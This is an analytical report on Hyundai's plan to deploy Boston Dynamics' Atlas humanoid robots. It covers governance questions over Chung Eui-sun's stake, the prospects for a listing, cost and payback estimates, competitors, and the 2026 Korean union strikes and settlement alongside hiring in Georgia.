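Boston Dynamics had no permanent chief executive for more than seven months, during which it opened the training center in Georgia and announced its expansion in Waltham. Rohit Prasad took over on October 7, according to KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*. He spent 12 years at Amazon, where he helped develop the Alexa voice assistant and later led work on the company's Nova AI models, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026). Because his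 background is in AI software, he will presumably rely on Hyundai's affiliates for manufacturing experience. He has a little over a year before Atlas could start work at the Metaplant.

### Chung's own interest

The Korea Corporate Governance Forum, which campaigns for shareholders' rights, objects to Chung buying any of SoftBank's shares. On July 21 it urged Hyundai Motor's board to have HMG Global buy all 9.65%, according to Kim (2026) in *Governance Forum*. Korean law bars directors from taking business opportunities that belong to their company, and large groups from passing promising ones to the controlling family. The forum said legal experts had raised this problem over Chung's original 20% stake, and that another purchase could become a test case for the revised Commercial Act.

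Chung would pay about 120 billion won for roughly 2.4% of Boston Dynamics. If the company is worth 30 trillion won, those shares are worth 720 billion, and the group's companies could have had the difference of about 600 billion. In Chung's defense, he pays the same price as they do, has funded a quarter of the losses, and may have a contractual duty to buy his part. But that duty is a weak defense if HMG Global is willing to take it on for him.

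Chung's stake also complicates business within the group. Hyundai and Kia will buy robots from Boston Dynamics, which will buy actuators from Mobis. If the carmakers overpaid by 10 million won for each of 25,000 robots, 250 billion won would move from them to Boston Dynamics, of which Chung would own a quarter. No evidence has emerged that this has happened, but Hyundai has not published the prices outsiders would need to check.

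A listing would also help Chung take full control of the group. Hyundai's main companies own shares in one another, and simplifying that structure while keeping control would be expensive for him. He may also face a large tax bill on shares from his father, Chung Mong-koo. Ahn (2026), in *How Boston Dynamics IPO could unlock Hyundai Motor Group’s ownership overhaul*, describes how a successful listing could bring him billions and help him cover both costs. His planned 25% stake would be worth about 1.3 trillion won at the price SoftBank is getting, and 25 trillion won at the top of the brokers' usual range.

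Chung's shares in Boston Dynamics give him a strong personal reason to want Atlas at work on time, and he chairs the group that will decide whether the robot has passed its tests. He would lose a great deal from a visible failure or an injury, which should discourage him from rushing. Even so, published results would matter more here than at a company whose chair had no shares in the robot maker.

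### When Boston Dynamics might go public

Hyundai has never announced a date for listing Boston Dynamics, but analysts quoted in *Inside Hyundai’s calculated silence on Boston Dynamics* in July 2025 said the market saw a listing as nearly certain, because it could help finance the succession. Lee reported in July 2026 that the market expected a Nasdaq listing around 2028.

The likely date for listing Boston Dynamics has since moved back. A senior Hyundai executive, speaking anonymously, told Reuters in September that a listing in 2027 "won't be easy", because Boston Dynamics was losing money and had yet to deploy Atlas at scale. Kim Joon-sung of Meritz Securities expects the listing in 2029 or 2030, after Hyundai has collected data from its own plants and improved the robot enough to sell it widely. Hyundai Motor's shares more than doubled after the January presentation but had lost much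 of that gain by September.

Nam reports that some investors took SoftBank's decision to sell as a sign that no listing was near, since SoftBank would otherwise have waited for a better price. The call option weakens that argument, because Hyundai could have used it to buy the shares before any listing. The executive's remarks are better evidence of whether a listing was near.

A listing could also hurt Hyundai Motor's other shareholders. They already own part of Boston Dynamics through the carmaker, and investors interested in the robot business might sell their Hyundai Motor shares to buy Boston Dynamics shares directly. Kim (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group Chairman Mulls Deepening Boston Dynamics IPO Dilemma*, adds that the Korean government's ban on dual listings, in which a parent and its subsidiary both trade publicly, makes the choice harder. It is unclear how such a ban would apply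 to an American company on Nasdaq.

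## The business case: costs, savings and sales to others

A factory has reason to use Atlas only if the robot saves more than it costs, and Boston Dynamics needs enough factories to reach that conclusion. Hyundai has not published a price for the robot or an estimate of what it would save at the Metaplant. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor to Deploy Humanoid Robots at Georgia Plant in 2028* (2026) noted on the day of the January announcement that the company had not disclosed a price. Outsiders must rely on analysts' estimates, which differ on some basic points.

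### Hyundai's reasons

Safety is the reason Hyundai stresses most. In its January release, Hyundai Motor Group said robots would do labor-intensive and high-risk work while people trained and supervised them. According to InsideEVs, the company also argues that workers could move to more complex and better-paid jobs. It also expects better quality, but it has not published injury or defect rates for the jobs it wants to give Atlas, so outsiders can't tell how much safety or quality could improve.

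Hyundai also wants to lead a new industry. It expects humanoids to become the largest part of the market for physical AI. In slides for its May investor session, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said it was starting with factories because they offer repetitive tasks, predictable surroundings and a "clear ROI model" (return on investment). Offices, shops and homes would come later.

Hyundai Motor Group plans to use its own plants as both the first market for Atlas and the source of its training data. In July, the group called the planned cycle of work and retraining a "data flywheel" (Hyundai Motor Group, 2026). The May slides mention "millions of hours" of data from the Georgia training center but give no date. A hundred robots working two shifts would take two and a half years to collect the first million hours.

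| Reason | Figures Hyundai has given | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer work | None | Injuries in the jobs Atlas would take over |
| Steadier quality | None | Current and expected error rates |
| A new industry to lead | Capacity for 30,000 robots a year | Expected sales and profit |
| Own plants as first market | More than 25,000 robots | Timetable and savings |
| Training data | "Millions of hours" | Date, and the improvement expected |
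| Sales and rentals to others | Over 500 customers and an average two-year payback, from existing products | Any figure for Atlas |

Most of these figures describe how much Hyundai plans to build. The only figure on a customer's return comes from robots that do different work.

### What an Atlas costs

The most quoted estimate is that an Atlas will cost about $140,000 to make when mass production starts and about $30,000 after 50,000 robots have been built. The Asia Business Daily gave both figures in its report on the May session but did not say who calculated them. The Investor attributed them to "industry estimates" and put the starting cost at $130,000 to $140,000. The text of Hyundai's slides contains no cost per robot, so the figures probably come from analysts rather than the company.

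Goldman Sachs added up the cost of the parts and estimated that Atlas could sell for about $120,000 at first, according to the Korean business newspaper Edaily. If both that price and the $140,000 production cost were right, Boston Dynamics would lose about $20,000 on every early robot. It might accept that loss to win customers, but the two estimates may be too rough to compare.

The certification company AI CERTs explains the $130,000 to $140,000 range differently, as a target price based on what an employer could pay and recover within two years from savings on one shift's labor. Samsung Securities used a cost of $80,000 a year per worker, at which a $130,000 robot pays for itself in about 1.6 years. If analysts set the price by assuming a two-year payback, it can't also be evidence that Atlas will achieve one.

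The website Live in the Future gave a much higher figure, writing that Boston Dynamics had committed to pricing Atlas below the cost of two American workers for two years, or about $320,000. The company's January announcements contain no such commitment, and the figure would in any case be an upper limit on the price.

### How the cost could fall

Making more robots lowers the cost of each one. If molds, test equipment and other tooling cost $100 million, they add $100,000 to the cost of each robot when Hyundai makes 1,000, but only $2,000 when it makes 50,000. Suppliers also charge less for large, steady orders, and workers get faster and waste fewer parts.

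Economists often describe this with a learning curve, on which cost falls by the same percentage each time total output doubles:

cost of robot *n* = starting cost × (*n* / *n₀*)^(−b)

Here *n₀* is the number of robots built when the starting cost applies, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. If Atlas costs $140,000 at the 1,000th robot, total output has to double 5.6 times to reach 50,000, and cost would have to fall by 24% with each doubling to reach $30,000. If the starting cost applies at the 100th robot, a 16% fall per doubling is enough. The estimate is ambitious but not absurd, since solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper per doubling over several decades.

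Actuators are the largest item, at 60% of the cost. That is about $84,000 of a $140,000 robot, or some $3,700 per actuator if the robot has 23. Notebookcheck reports that Hyundai plans to cut the price of actuators and gears by 70% by 2030, but doubts that the company can do so without making them less durable. Repairs to actuators that wear out early would offset some of the savings.

If Hyundai met its reported target of cutting actuator costs by 70%, the actuators would cost about $25,000 and the whole robot $81,000. To reach the $30,000 estimate, the cost of everything else, including the batteries, cameras, computer, hands and assembly work, would then have to fall from $56,000 to less than $5,000.

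It also requires about twice as many robots as Hyundai and Kia plan to use. The Investor reports that the 50,000 is cumulative production. If output reaches 30,000 a year in 2030, the total will pass 50,000 around the end of that year at the earliest, unless production grows unusually fast before then, so the Metaplant's first robots will be expensive.

### Will customers recover their money in two years?

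In January, Boston Dynamics said that most customers would recover their investment in Atlas within two years of adopting it, as they do with Spot and Stretch. The usual way to test such a claim is to calculate the payback period, the time a robot needs to save as much money as it cost:

payback in years = (price + installation) / (hourly labor cost × hours covered a year × robot speed relative to a person − yearly upkeep)

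A Metaplant production worker earns an average of $58,105 a year, according to a MotorTrend figure cited by Live in the Future. Adding 30% for benefits and overhead brings this to about $75,500, close to Samsung Securities' figure of $80,000. Over 250 eight-hour shifts, or 2,000 hours, $75,500 works out to $37.75 an hour.

Live in the Future puts upkeep at $9,500 a year, a figure it traces to Korean union sources. This seems low for a robot with so many motors, but no better estimate is available. Installation costs are unknown, so the calculation below assumes $50,000 per robot for software connections, safety assessment and setting up the work area. It also assumes that Boston Dynamics sells the robots at their estimated production cost and makes no profit.

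| Hours covered a year | Speed relative to a person | Net saving a year | Payback at $140,000 | Payback at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | Half | $28,250 | 6.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 2,000 (one shift) | Full | $66,000 | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | Half | $66,000 | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | Full | $141,500 | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | Half | $103,750 | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
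| 6,000 (three shifts) | Full | $217,000 | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |

At $30,000, Atlas would meet the two-year claim in every case except half speed on a single shift. At $140,000, it would have to do about 2,770 hours of a person's work each year. To do that, it would have to work at 69% of human speed on two shifts, 46% on three, or faster than a person on one. UBTech, the Chinese robot maker, said in early 2026 that its own humanoid was 30% to 50% as productive as a person. A robot at that level would miss the target on two shifts but might just reach it on three, which Hyundai hopes to run at the Metaplant by 2028.

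The formula also leaves out the cost of human help, which matters more than any other omission. If one worker looks after ten robots, a tenth of that worker's cost has to be subtracted from each robot's savings. A half-speed robot on two shifts would then take 3.7 years to pay back $190,000 instead of 2.9. If one worker looks after only two half-speed robots, that worker's time cancels out the labor the robots replace, so they would save nothing even if they were free.

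The most important unknown is therefore how much human work Atlas does in a year, minus the help it needs. Wages, upkeep and installation matter less. For example, even if installation cost nothing, a half-speed robot priced at $140,000 and working two shifts would take slightly more than two years to pay for itself.

Live in the Future estimates a much shorter payback period of eight months. It assumes that one $130,000 robot does the work of 2.5 people, and it leaves out installation and upkeep. It also attributes to Hyundai the claim that Atlas is three times as efficient as a person at repetitive tasks, but that claim doesn't appear in Hyundai's or Boston Dynamics' January announcements. In another article, the site calculates that a robot costs $5.07 an hour, assuming it works 7,000 hours a year for five years.

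With less generous assumptions, the robot has almost no cost advantage. If a $140,000 Atlas works two shifts for three years, its minimum design life, it costs about $18 an hour including installation and upkeep. If it works at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $36 with the robot and $37.75 with the person. A longer working life would greatly reduce the robot's hourly cost.

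Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, said in January that it could be years before robots replaced human workers, The Decoder reported. If he is right, early customers can't count on saving a full wage, and the return would have to come from fewer injuries, lower staff turnover or higher output. These benefits could be large in jobs that new hires leave after two weeks. If they were worth $10,000 a year per robot, payback for the half-speed robot on two shifts would fall from 2.9 to 2.5 years.

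### Renting robots, and what Spot and Stretch show

Customers who don't want to take this risk may be able to rent robots through a subscription, known as robots-as-a-service (RaaS), that also covers maintenance, software updates and remote monitoring. Hyundai Motor Group says this gives customers an "immediate ROI" and names the logistics companies DHL and Maersk and the food company Nestlé as existing customers. They must be using Spot or Stretch robots, because Boston Dynamics had promised all of its 2026 Atlas robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind.

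Renting makes the payback period less important to the customer, who only needs the robot to save more each month than it costs. Under the assumptions above, Boston Dynamics would have to charge about $6,100 a month for three years to recover the cost of an early Atlas, before interest or profit. On two shifts, a half-speed robot does about $6,300 worth of work a month, barely more than that rent, and a full-speed one does about $12,600.

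Renting moves the financial risk to the supplier. A customer who returns the robot after six months will have paid about $36,000 toward Boston Dynamics' $190,000 outlay, and the company can't reuse the installation work elsewhere. A thousand rented robots would tie up $190 million, nearly half as much as Boston Dynamics lost in 2025. But renting also gives the company a strong reason to keep the robots working, and offering short contracts would show that it has confidence in Atlas.

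Boston Dynamics has shown with Spot and Stretch that it can sell robots to ordinary businesses and maintain them for years. The May slides list more than 500 customers, including the chipmakers Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments. They give Spot's average time between human interventions as 3,000 hours, which would be excellent for a robot on a production line. The company has deployed over 2,000 Spot and Stretch robots, or about four per customer, while Hyundai's plans for Atlas depend on much larger orders.

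The slides also state that customers average a two-year payback, which is presumably the basis for the Atlas claim. Boston Dynamics hasn't published the underlying data, and many customers could wait longer than the average. Spot also saves money differently from Atlas. It inspects equipment, and the benefits on the slides include avoided breakdowns and lower energy use. Catching one failing pump before it stops a factory might pay for the robot. Atlas has to earn its return by handling parts one at a time, at a good pace, all day. Stretch is a better comparison because it takes over manual unloading, but Boston Dynamics has not published a separate payback figure for it.

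A good return for customers does not guarantee one for the supplier. Boston Dynamics was still making large losses in 2025, more than five years after it began selling Spot.

### Customers outside the group

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that already uses Spot, is the first prospective Atlas customer outside the car industry that Boston Dynamics has named. The two companies announced on November 17, 2026 that they would test Atlas at GlobalFoundries' main sites from early 2027, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). The tests haven't started, according to the article, although its headline describes Atlas as already "deployed" at a chip factory.

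The aim is to find tasks Atlas could do in a chip factory, learn what GlobalFoundries would require, and begin training the robot for specific jobs. GlobalFoundries hasn't yet decided how it would use Atlas, so this is early research, not an order. The Korea Daily doesn't say how many robots are involved or whether GlobalFoundries is paying for them.

GlobalFoundries knows the supplier well, having used Spot in Vermont for more than four years. It recently put two of the robots in Singapore, in the area beneath the production floor that houses pumps and other utilities. Between April and November they walked about 900 kilometers and made more than 90,000 inspections, or roughly 200 per robot per day, and 99% of their missions succeeded. The company is probably satisfied with Spot, since it now plans to use it at its New York and Dresden plants as well.

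Chip factories could also suit Atlas financially because they run day and night, all year. At 8,000 hours a year and the Georgia labor cost, even a half-speed robot would pay back $190,000 in 1.3 years. But in the production area, it would have to meet strict cleanliness rules and work around very expensive equipment. The utility areas where Spot already works look like an easier place to start.

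Several of the carmakers that would be the most obvious next buyers for Atlas have chosen other robots. Axios reported that Mercedes-Benz has bought a stake in Apptronik and is testing its robots. BMW has ordered robots from Figure, and Tesla is developing its own. Carmakers might also hesitate to put a competitor's robots on their production lines because the robots have cameras and data connections. Hyundai's slides list logistics, energy, construction, food and drink, and oil and gas as later markets.

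Hyundai also plans to build robots for other companies. In July it said the robot cluster at Saemangeum in Korea would make them for smaller firms that lack production expertise. This could earn Hyundai money even if a rival's design proves more popular than Atlas.

### Cheaper robots, simpler machines and sales within the group

Chinese humanoids are the most obvious threat on price. Unitree launched its small G1 in 2024 at $16,000, about a ninth of the estimated early cost of an Atlas. The G1 is far too small and weak to carry suspension struts all day, but a larger Chinese robot would be a more serious competitor, even if it were slower. If installation and upkeep cost the same as for Atlas, a $40,000 robot working two shifts at half human speed would pay for itself in 1.4 years, about as fast as a $140,000 Atlas at full speed.

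Hyundai plans to compete by combining high performance with large-scale production and local support. In its May slides, the company says manufacturing in America would let it reach North American customers directly and localize the supply chain, while a second base in Korea would help lower costs. This is a reasonable strategy for winning customers who value reliability and quick repairs. But Chinese companies also have large factories and experienced suppliers, so Hyundai's scale may not give it much of a lead.

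Simpler robots could be as much of a problem for Atlas, and one may come from Hyundai itself. The Korean news outlet Newspim reported in September 2026 that Hyundai and Kia's Robotics LAB, which is separate from Boston Dynamics, is developing its own two-armed robot. The work includes navigation for mobile robots, which suggests that the robot will have wheels. A wheeled robot could compete with Atlas for the sequencing work, and it could stop without falling over.

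Boston Dynamics argues that Atlas can start work without the fixed equipment or rebuilding that other automation typically needs. A design that can do many jobs should also sell in larger numbers, which would lower its cost. But a wheeled robot would also need little rebuilding. If the only job were sequencing parts, Hyundai would have good reason to buy whichever of its two robots is cheaper per part.

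The third objection is that a company selling mainly to its owner hasn't shown that anyone else wants the product. Hyundai sees these in-house sales as a strength. Kim Heung-soo, the group's strategy chief, presented the 25,000 robots as "captive demand", and The Asia Business Daily described the aim as removing the uncertainty of entering a new market. Guaranteed orders let suppliers invest early, which is hard for a start-up to arrange.

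But the guaranteed demand depends on more than sequencing, the robots' first job. According to Edaily, Goldman Sachs estimated that about 10% of Hyundai and Kia's 90,000 manufacturing workers do sequencing and about 40% do final assembly, and concluded that 30,000 robots a year was not an overly ambitious target in the short term. Sequencing alone, though, employs only about 9,000 people. If they work in two shifts, replacing all of their labor would take 4,500 robots working at human speed or 9,000 at half that speed.

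Most of the 25,000 robots would therefore need other work, mainly assembly, which is much harder and isn't due to begin until around 2030. If assembly proves too difficult, Hyundai's own factories will need far too few robots to bring the cost down to $30,000. Hyundai would then have to sell the remaining robots to other companies while Atlas was still expensive.

### What Hyundai told investors in August 2026

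At its investor day on August 26, 2026, Hyundai Motor Company added some ideas about how to sell robots but did not say how much they would earn. José Muñoz, the chief executive, said the company's car dealers offered "existing potential distribution". He also said Hyundai Capital, the group's finance company, was looking into whether it could finance sales. Financing would help buyers with the large upfront cost, but dealers seem less useful because a factory buying humanoids needs software engineers and safety specialists more than a local showroom.

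Hyundai Motor Company raised its 2030 target for operating profit from 8–9% of revenue to more than 9%. It attributed the increase to hybrid cars and a cut in the cost of sales equal to 3% of revenue. Half of that cut would come from savings over the life of a vehicle, a third from cheaper materials, and the rest from buying and making more parts locally. The company did not attribute any of the increase to robots and gave no forecast for robot sales or profit.

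Leaving robots out of the target was sensible. If all 25,000 robots worked two shifts at half speed and replaced labor at the Georgia rate, they would save about $1.65 billion a year after upkeep, or roughly 2.3 trillion won. Hyundai Motor had revenue of 95.2 trillion won in the first half of 2026, so the saving would equal a little over 1% of its annual revenue, and Hyundai would have to share it with Kia. The robots would also cost $4.75 billion to buy and install at the early price, and few of them will be working before 2030.

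The day after the event, NH Investment & Securities cut its target for Hyundai Motor's share price from 760,000 to 620,000 won because the company had not given more detail on its new businesses, according to 고 (2026), in *현대차 로보틱스 신사업 구체화 부재에 목표주가 하향, NH투자증권 “기대감 점점 낮아진다”*. The broker's analyst said robotics was on schedule but expected enthusiasm to fade without new plans. The new target was still about 50% above the share price.

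In October, the Korean news outlet Newspim wrote that a higher valuation for the robot business would not automatically raise Hyundai's profits or dividends. *공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI* (설, 2026) lists safety, accuracy and cost as the remaining tests for Atlas and describes Chung's task as turning physical AI into new profit.

Financial News (2026) reported in September that LS Securities considered Hyundai Mobis, the actuator supplier, the affiliate most likely to benefit first and thought the related revenue could begin in 2027. Mobis has since said it will start supplying the actuators in 2028. It will earn money on each robot built, whether or not the robot saves money for the factory that uses it.

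## What the plan means for workers in Korea and Georgia

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea has fought the Atlas plan harder than anyone in Georgia, where Hyundai plans to use the robots first. The union, a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, negotiates pay every year for about 40,000 members and can legally strike if the talks fail. The Metaplant appears to have no union contract, so Hyundai can introduce Atlas there without bargaining with the workforce.

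As of July 2026, Hyundai had not decided whether to use humanoids in its Korean plants, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026). But the group wants to extend Atlas to its other factories eventually, and the union believes its members are already losing work to the Georgia plant.

### The union's first response

On January 22, 2026, 17 days after Hyundai presented its plan, Hyundai Motor's Korean union warned of "employment shocks" in a letter to members. It said not one robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between labor and management, according to *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News.

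The union accused Hyundai of wanting robots to save on wages. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported the union's example, in which three workers cost 300 million won a year while a robot costs only its upkeep after purchase. To do the work of three people, one Atlas would have to run around the clock at human speed, which no published test has shown it can do.

The union also complained that two Korean plants were short of work because Hyundai was moving output to the Metaplant, according to Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Motor Labour Union Vows To Block Humanoid Robots Without Prior Approval*. The union put the Metaplant's output at under 100,000 cars a year and pointed to the plan for 500,000 by 2028. Industry estimates from the summer's strikes imply that Hyundai's Korean lines build about 460 cars an hour, or 1.8 million a year on two shifts. An extra 400,000 cars from Georgia would equal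 more than a fifth of that. Korea's loss should be smaller, because some of those cars will be Kias and others will add to sales rather than replace Korean-built cars.

A week later the union connected the two complaints. It predicted that Hyundai would first move production to foreign plants where it could use robots, then leave Korean factories idle, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds*. If the union is right, even a veto over robots in Korea would not fully protect its members, because Hyundai could respect the veto and still build more of its cars in Georgia.

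Atlas can't have caused the shortages the union complained about in January, since it won't start regular work in Georgia until 2028. US tariffs of 15% give Hyundai a strong reason to build cars in America with or without humanoids. Robots could later make moving production there more attractive, but the union would have clashed with Hyundai over the Metaplant anyway.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, compared the union's stance to that of the Luddites, English workers who broke textile machines in the early 19th century. He said society could not avoid the "massive cart" rolling toward it and had to adapt. The Metal Workers' Union replied that the Hyundai branch had only asked for talks under its existing collective agreement, because Atlas could affect safety, working methods and jobs.

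### From demands to strikes

When the union finalized its demands for the year on April 16, robots were one issue among many. It wanted an extra 149,600 won a month in base pay and bonuses totaling 30% of the previous year's net profit, or about 3.1 trillion won. It also asked for later retirement, shorter hours and new hires to replace people who left, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026).

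The union addressed robots most directly in its demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". It also wanted fixed monthly pay for production workers, who currently earn an hourly wage plus allowances for overtime and night shifts. Under the current system, workers could keep their jobs but lose income if robots reduced the hours available.

On June 12, the union declared that the talks had broken down after management refused to make an offer covering the union's separate demands as a package. Choi (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations* that the union kept a joint committee on job security open.

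On June 24, union members voted for a strike. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reported that more than 86% of all members supported it, while Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, gave 92%. The higher figure is probably the share of votes cast, which would mean about 94% of members voted. A state mediation committee ended its work the next day, giving the union the legal right to strike.

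Workers began striking on July 13, ending each shift two hours early for three days. More partial strikes followed, and on August 21 workers held their first full-day strike in ten years. Each worker struck for 60 hours in total, which stopped the lines for 120 hours across the two shifts.

*Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites an estimate from industry sources that the strikes reduced Hyundai's production by about 55,200 cars and its sales by more than 2.3 trillion won. That is about 42 million won (roughly $30,000) per car, a believable average price. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives a looser figure of more than 1 trillion won. Both figures are for sales rather than profit, and Hyundai can recover some of those sales by building more cars later.

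### How much of the strike was about robots

Some reports called this the world's first strike against humanoid robots. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) gives only one cause, Hyundai's plan to put Atlas on the production line.

Hyundai and its union had made some progress on robots before the strikes began, but they were still far apart on pay. A week before the first walkout, they were close to a special accord on consulting the union about AI, electric-car plants and other new business, according to 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026). On July 8 they agreed to study fixed monthly pay and then set up a joint task force on how to introduce it. The day the strikes began, a Hyundai official said labor and management had agreed to research and discuss the robot question together.

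After the dispute ended, 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) listed base pay, bonuses, retirement and the return of dismissed workers among the main disagreements, but did not mention robots. Lee's August article did count new technology among the key issues that delayed a deal. Robots probably made the dispute harder to settle, but a promise about them alone would not have prevented the strikes.

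The strikes won union members more money, but there is little sign that they won much more say over robots. In July the company offered an extra 89,000 won a month, a bonus of 350% of monthly pay plus 10 million won, and 15 shares, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. The final deal raised base pay by 100,000 won and the bonus to 400% plus 12.7 million won, with the same number of shares.

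### What the settlement says about robots

The two sides reached a tentative deal on August 25. According to *현대차 노사 임협 잠정합의···성과금 400%+1270만원* (권, 2026), they agreed that physical AI and robotics were essential to the company's competitiveness and that Hyundai would share its progress on new businesses and technology. They also promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry.

Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported that the sides will "discuss" employment matters when Hyundai rolls out new businesses (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026). The union thus gained a promise of information and of talks about jobs. Published accounts of the deal do not mention a veto, a requirement for the union's consent or a guarantee that nobody will lose a job to a robot.

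Even the promise of talks is fairly weak. Hyundai could decide to introduce a robot first and discuss the effect on jobs afterward. It is also unclear whether putting Atlas on an existing line would count as a "new business". The union made a concession in principle. In January it had said workers would not welcome Atlas under any circumstances, but in August it accepted that robotics was essential.

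| Union demand | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No robots without the union's agreement | No veto reported; Hyundai will share information |
| Guaranteed jobs and conditions as AI comes in | Talks about employment when new businesses start |
| Fixed monthly pay | A study, then a joint task force |
| New hires to replace people who leave | 500 technical workers by the end of 2028 |
| 149,600 won more base pay a month | 100,000 won |
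| 30% of net profit as bonuses | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus raised from 750% to 800% | Put off until the 2027 talks |
| Retirement at up to 65 | Yes, if the law changes |

The 500 new jobs are the most concrete protection in the deal. Hyundai is to hire 200 people in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the settlement as close to a trade between job security and the pace of the factory's transformation. But Hyundai needed some of these workers anyway. *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의* (이, 2026) attributes the hiring to retirements and the opening of a new plant.

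The number of planned hires is also small. Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in the past decade, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), so the new hires would replace about one in 20. The site is openly hostile to the union's leaders, but it is right that the hiring has yet to happen, and nothing in the published terms stops Hyundai from reducing its workforce through retirement at the same time.

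Members approved the deal on August 31 by 19,183 votes to 11,914, with 61.55% of ballots in favor. More than 8,000 members didn't vote, so the yes votes came from only 48% of the membership. Members couldn't vote on the robot clauses separately, so the result is a good measure of their support for the whole package but not for those clauses.

The union still has more influence over robots in Korea than the new wording suggests. It keeps its existing collective agreement, which it cited in January when it asked for talks. Woo and Kim report in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that the union's consent in 2020 allowed Hyundai to introduce One-Kit, a production method that was expected to need fewer workers. Hyundai has just lost 120 hours of production, so it has good reason to seek consent again, even if the contract doesn't require it.

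The next chance to negotiate stronger terms will come in 2027. *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) reports that the two sides postponed their dispute over regular bonuses to that year's collective bargaining. The union could raise robots again in those talks, before Atlas starts work in Georgia and probably well before Hyundai brings it to Korea.

### Kia's settlement

Kia's union asked for more specific protection than Hyundai's union did. It wanted Kia to consult it whenever new technology or machines came in, according to Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026). Kim's *Kia Union Demands Job Guarantees Amid AI, Robotics Push* (2026) reported that the union also proposed a contract clause requiring Kia to guarantee total employment when it made such changes. This guarantee would let Kia move workers between jobs but not reduce their number, so it could protect them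 better than a right to be consulted.

Kia reached its own tentative deal on August 25, with the same 100,000-won rise in base pay as Hyundai's, plus bonuses and 47 Kia shares. In a separate accord on job security, both sides agreed to respond together to changes in the industry and try to turn stronger competitiveness into stable employment, according to iNews24. A promise to try is much weaker than the guarantee the union wanted.

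Members were due to vote on August 28. Approval would make 2026 Kia's sixth straight year without a strike. Kia also plans to use Atlas first in Georgia, in 2029. Neither its union's agreement nor the Hyundai union's would give Korean workers a say over robots in an American plant.

### Jobs, pay and training in Georgia

In Georgia, Hyundai's main public commitment on jobs is to the state. The company has promised to create 8,100 jobs at the site, and state and local governments offered $2.1 billion in tax breaks and other support, according to AJC (2026). That is about $259,000 per job.

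Nothing reported about the incentive agreement suggests that it limits the number of robots. It may still restrain automation indirectly, because robots presumably don't count toward its target of 8,100 jobs, and Hyundai would fall short if they took over too many of the jobs it planned to create. The size of this effect depends on how much of the $2.1 billion in incentives Hyundai would lose by missing the target.

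The car factory had more than 1,700 employees in May 2026, Van Brimmer reported. The figure of more than 3,800 at the end of 2025 presumably includes affiliates on the same site. Hyundai plans to hire at least 1,000 more assembly workers as it adds shifts, which would bring the factory to about 2,700. It expects the whole campus, which includes a battery plant and five suppliers, to employ 8,500 people eventually. Most of the promised jobs will therefore have to come from those other companies, if the agreement counts their workers.

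The Metaplant already employs fewer people for each robot than most car factories. According to Huxiu, it opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or roughly one robot for every two people, compared with about one for every seven at a traditional plant. By May 2026 it had more than 1,000 robots. The factory has brought jobs to Bryan County, but a less automated plant would probably have brought more for the same number of cars.

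Hyundai does not appear to have published a starting wage for production workers. The average of $58,105 a year is a useful guide to what the factory pays, but new hires may earn less.

All new hires train through Georgia Quick Start, a state-funded program with a 90,000-square-foot (8,400-square-meter) center beside the factory. After learning to identify parts and use tools, assembly trainees spend a 40-hour week on a practice line, where they install steering wheels, airbags, wiring, brake lines and trim. Other courses teach people to program robots and maintain equipment. Roach, the head of general assembly, said very few local recruits had worked in the car industry before.

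The program helps workers if Hyundai gives them jobs looking after Atlas, since the state already pays to teach related skills. But the assembly course prepares people for work Hyundai wants Atlas to begin doing by 2030. For now, workers have little reason to worry. Boston Dynamics' leaders said at CES that Atlas wasn't dexterous enough to threaten many jobs.

Stubbs, the plant's chief administrative officer, told Van Brimmer that Hyundai did not build the Metaplant to become a "dark factory" run entirely by robots, and called the idea a "sci-fi fantasy". The claim is believable, but a plant can employ thousands of people and still hire fewer than it would have without robots. Unlike the Korean union, workers in Georgia have no negotiated right to learn about Hyundai's plans in advance.

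### Will people end up training the robots?

Hyundai has responded to fears about jobs by saying that people will train and supervise the robots. Vice chair Jaehoon Chang said in January that robots would create new kinds of work. Some of this work already exists, such as teleoperating Atlas at the training center in Georgia.

The number of jobs looking after robots matters most. If one person looks after ten robots that each work half as fast as a person, the robots do the work of five people on each shift and need one person to tend them. If Atlas is to pay for itself mainly by saving labor, the same production will need fewer people.

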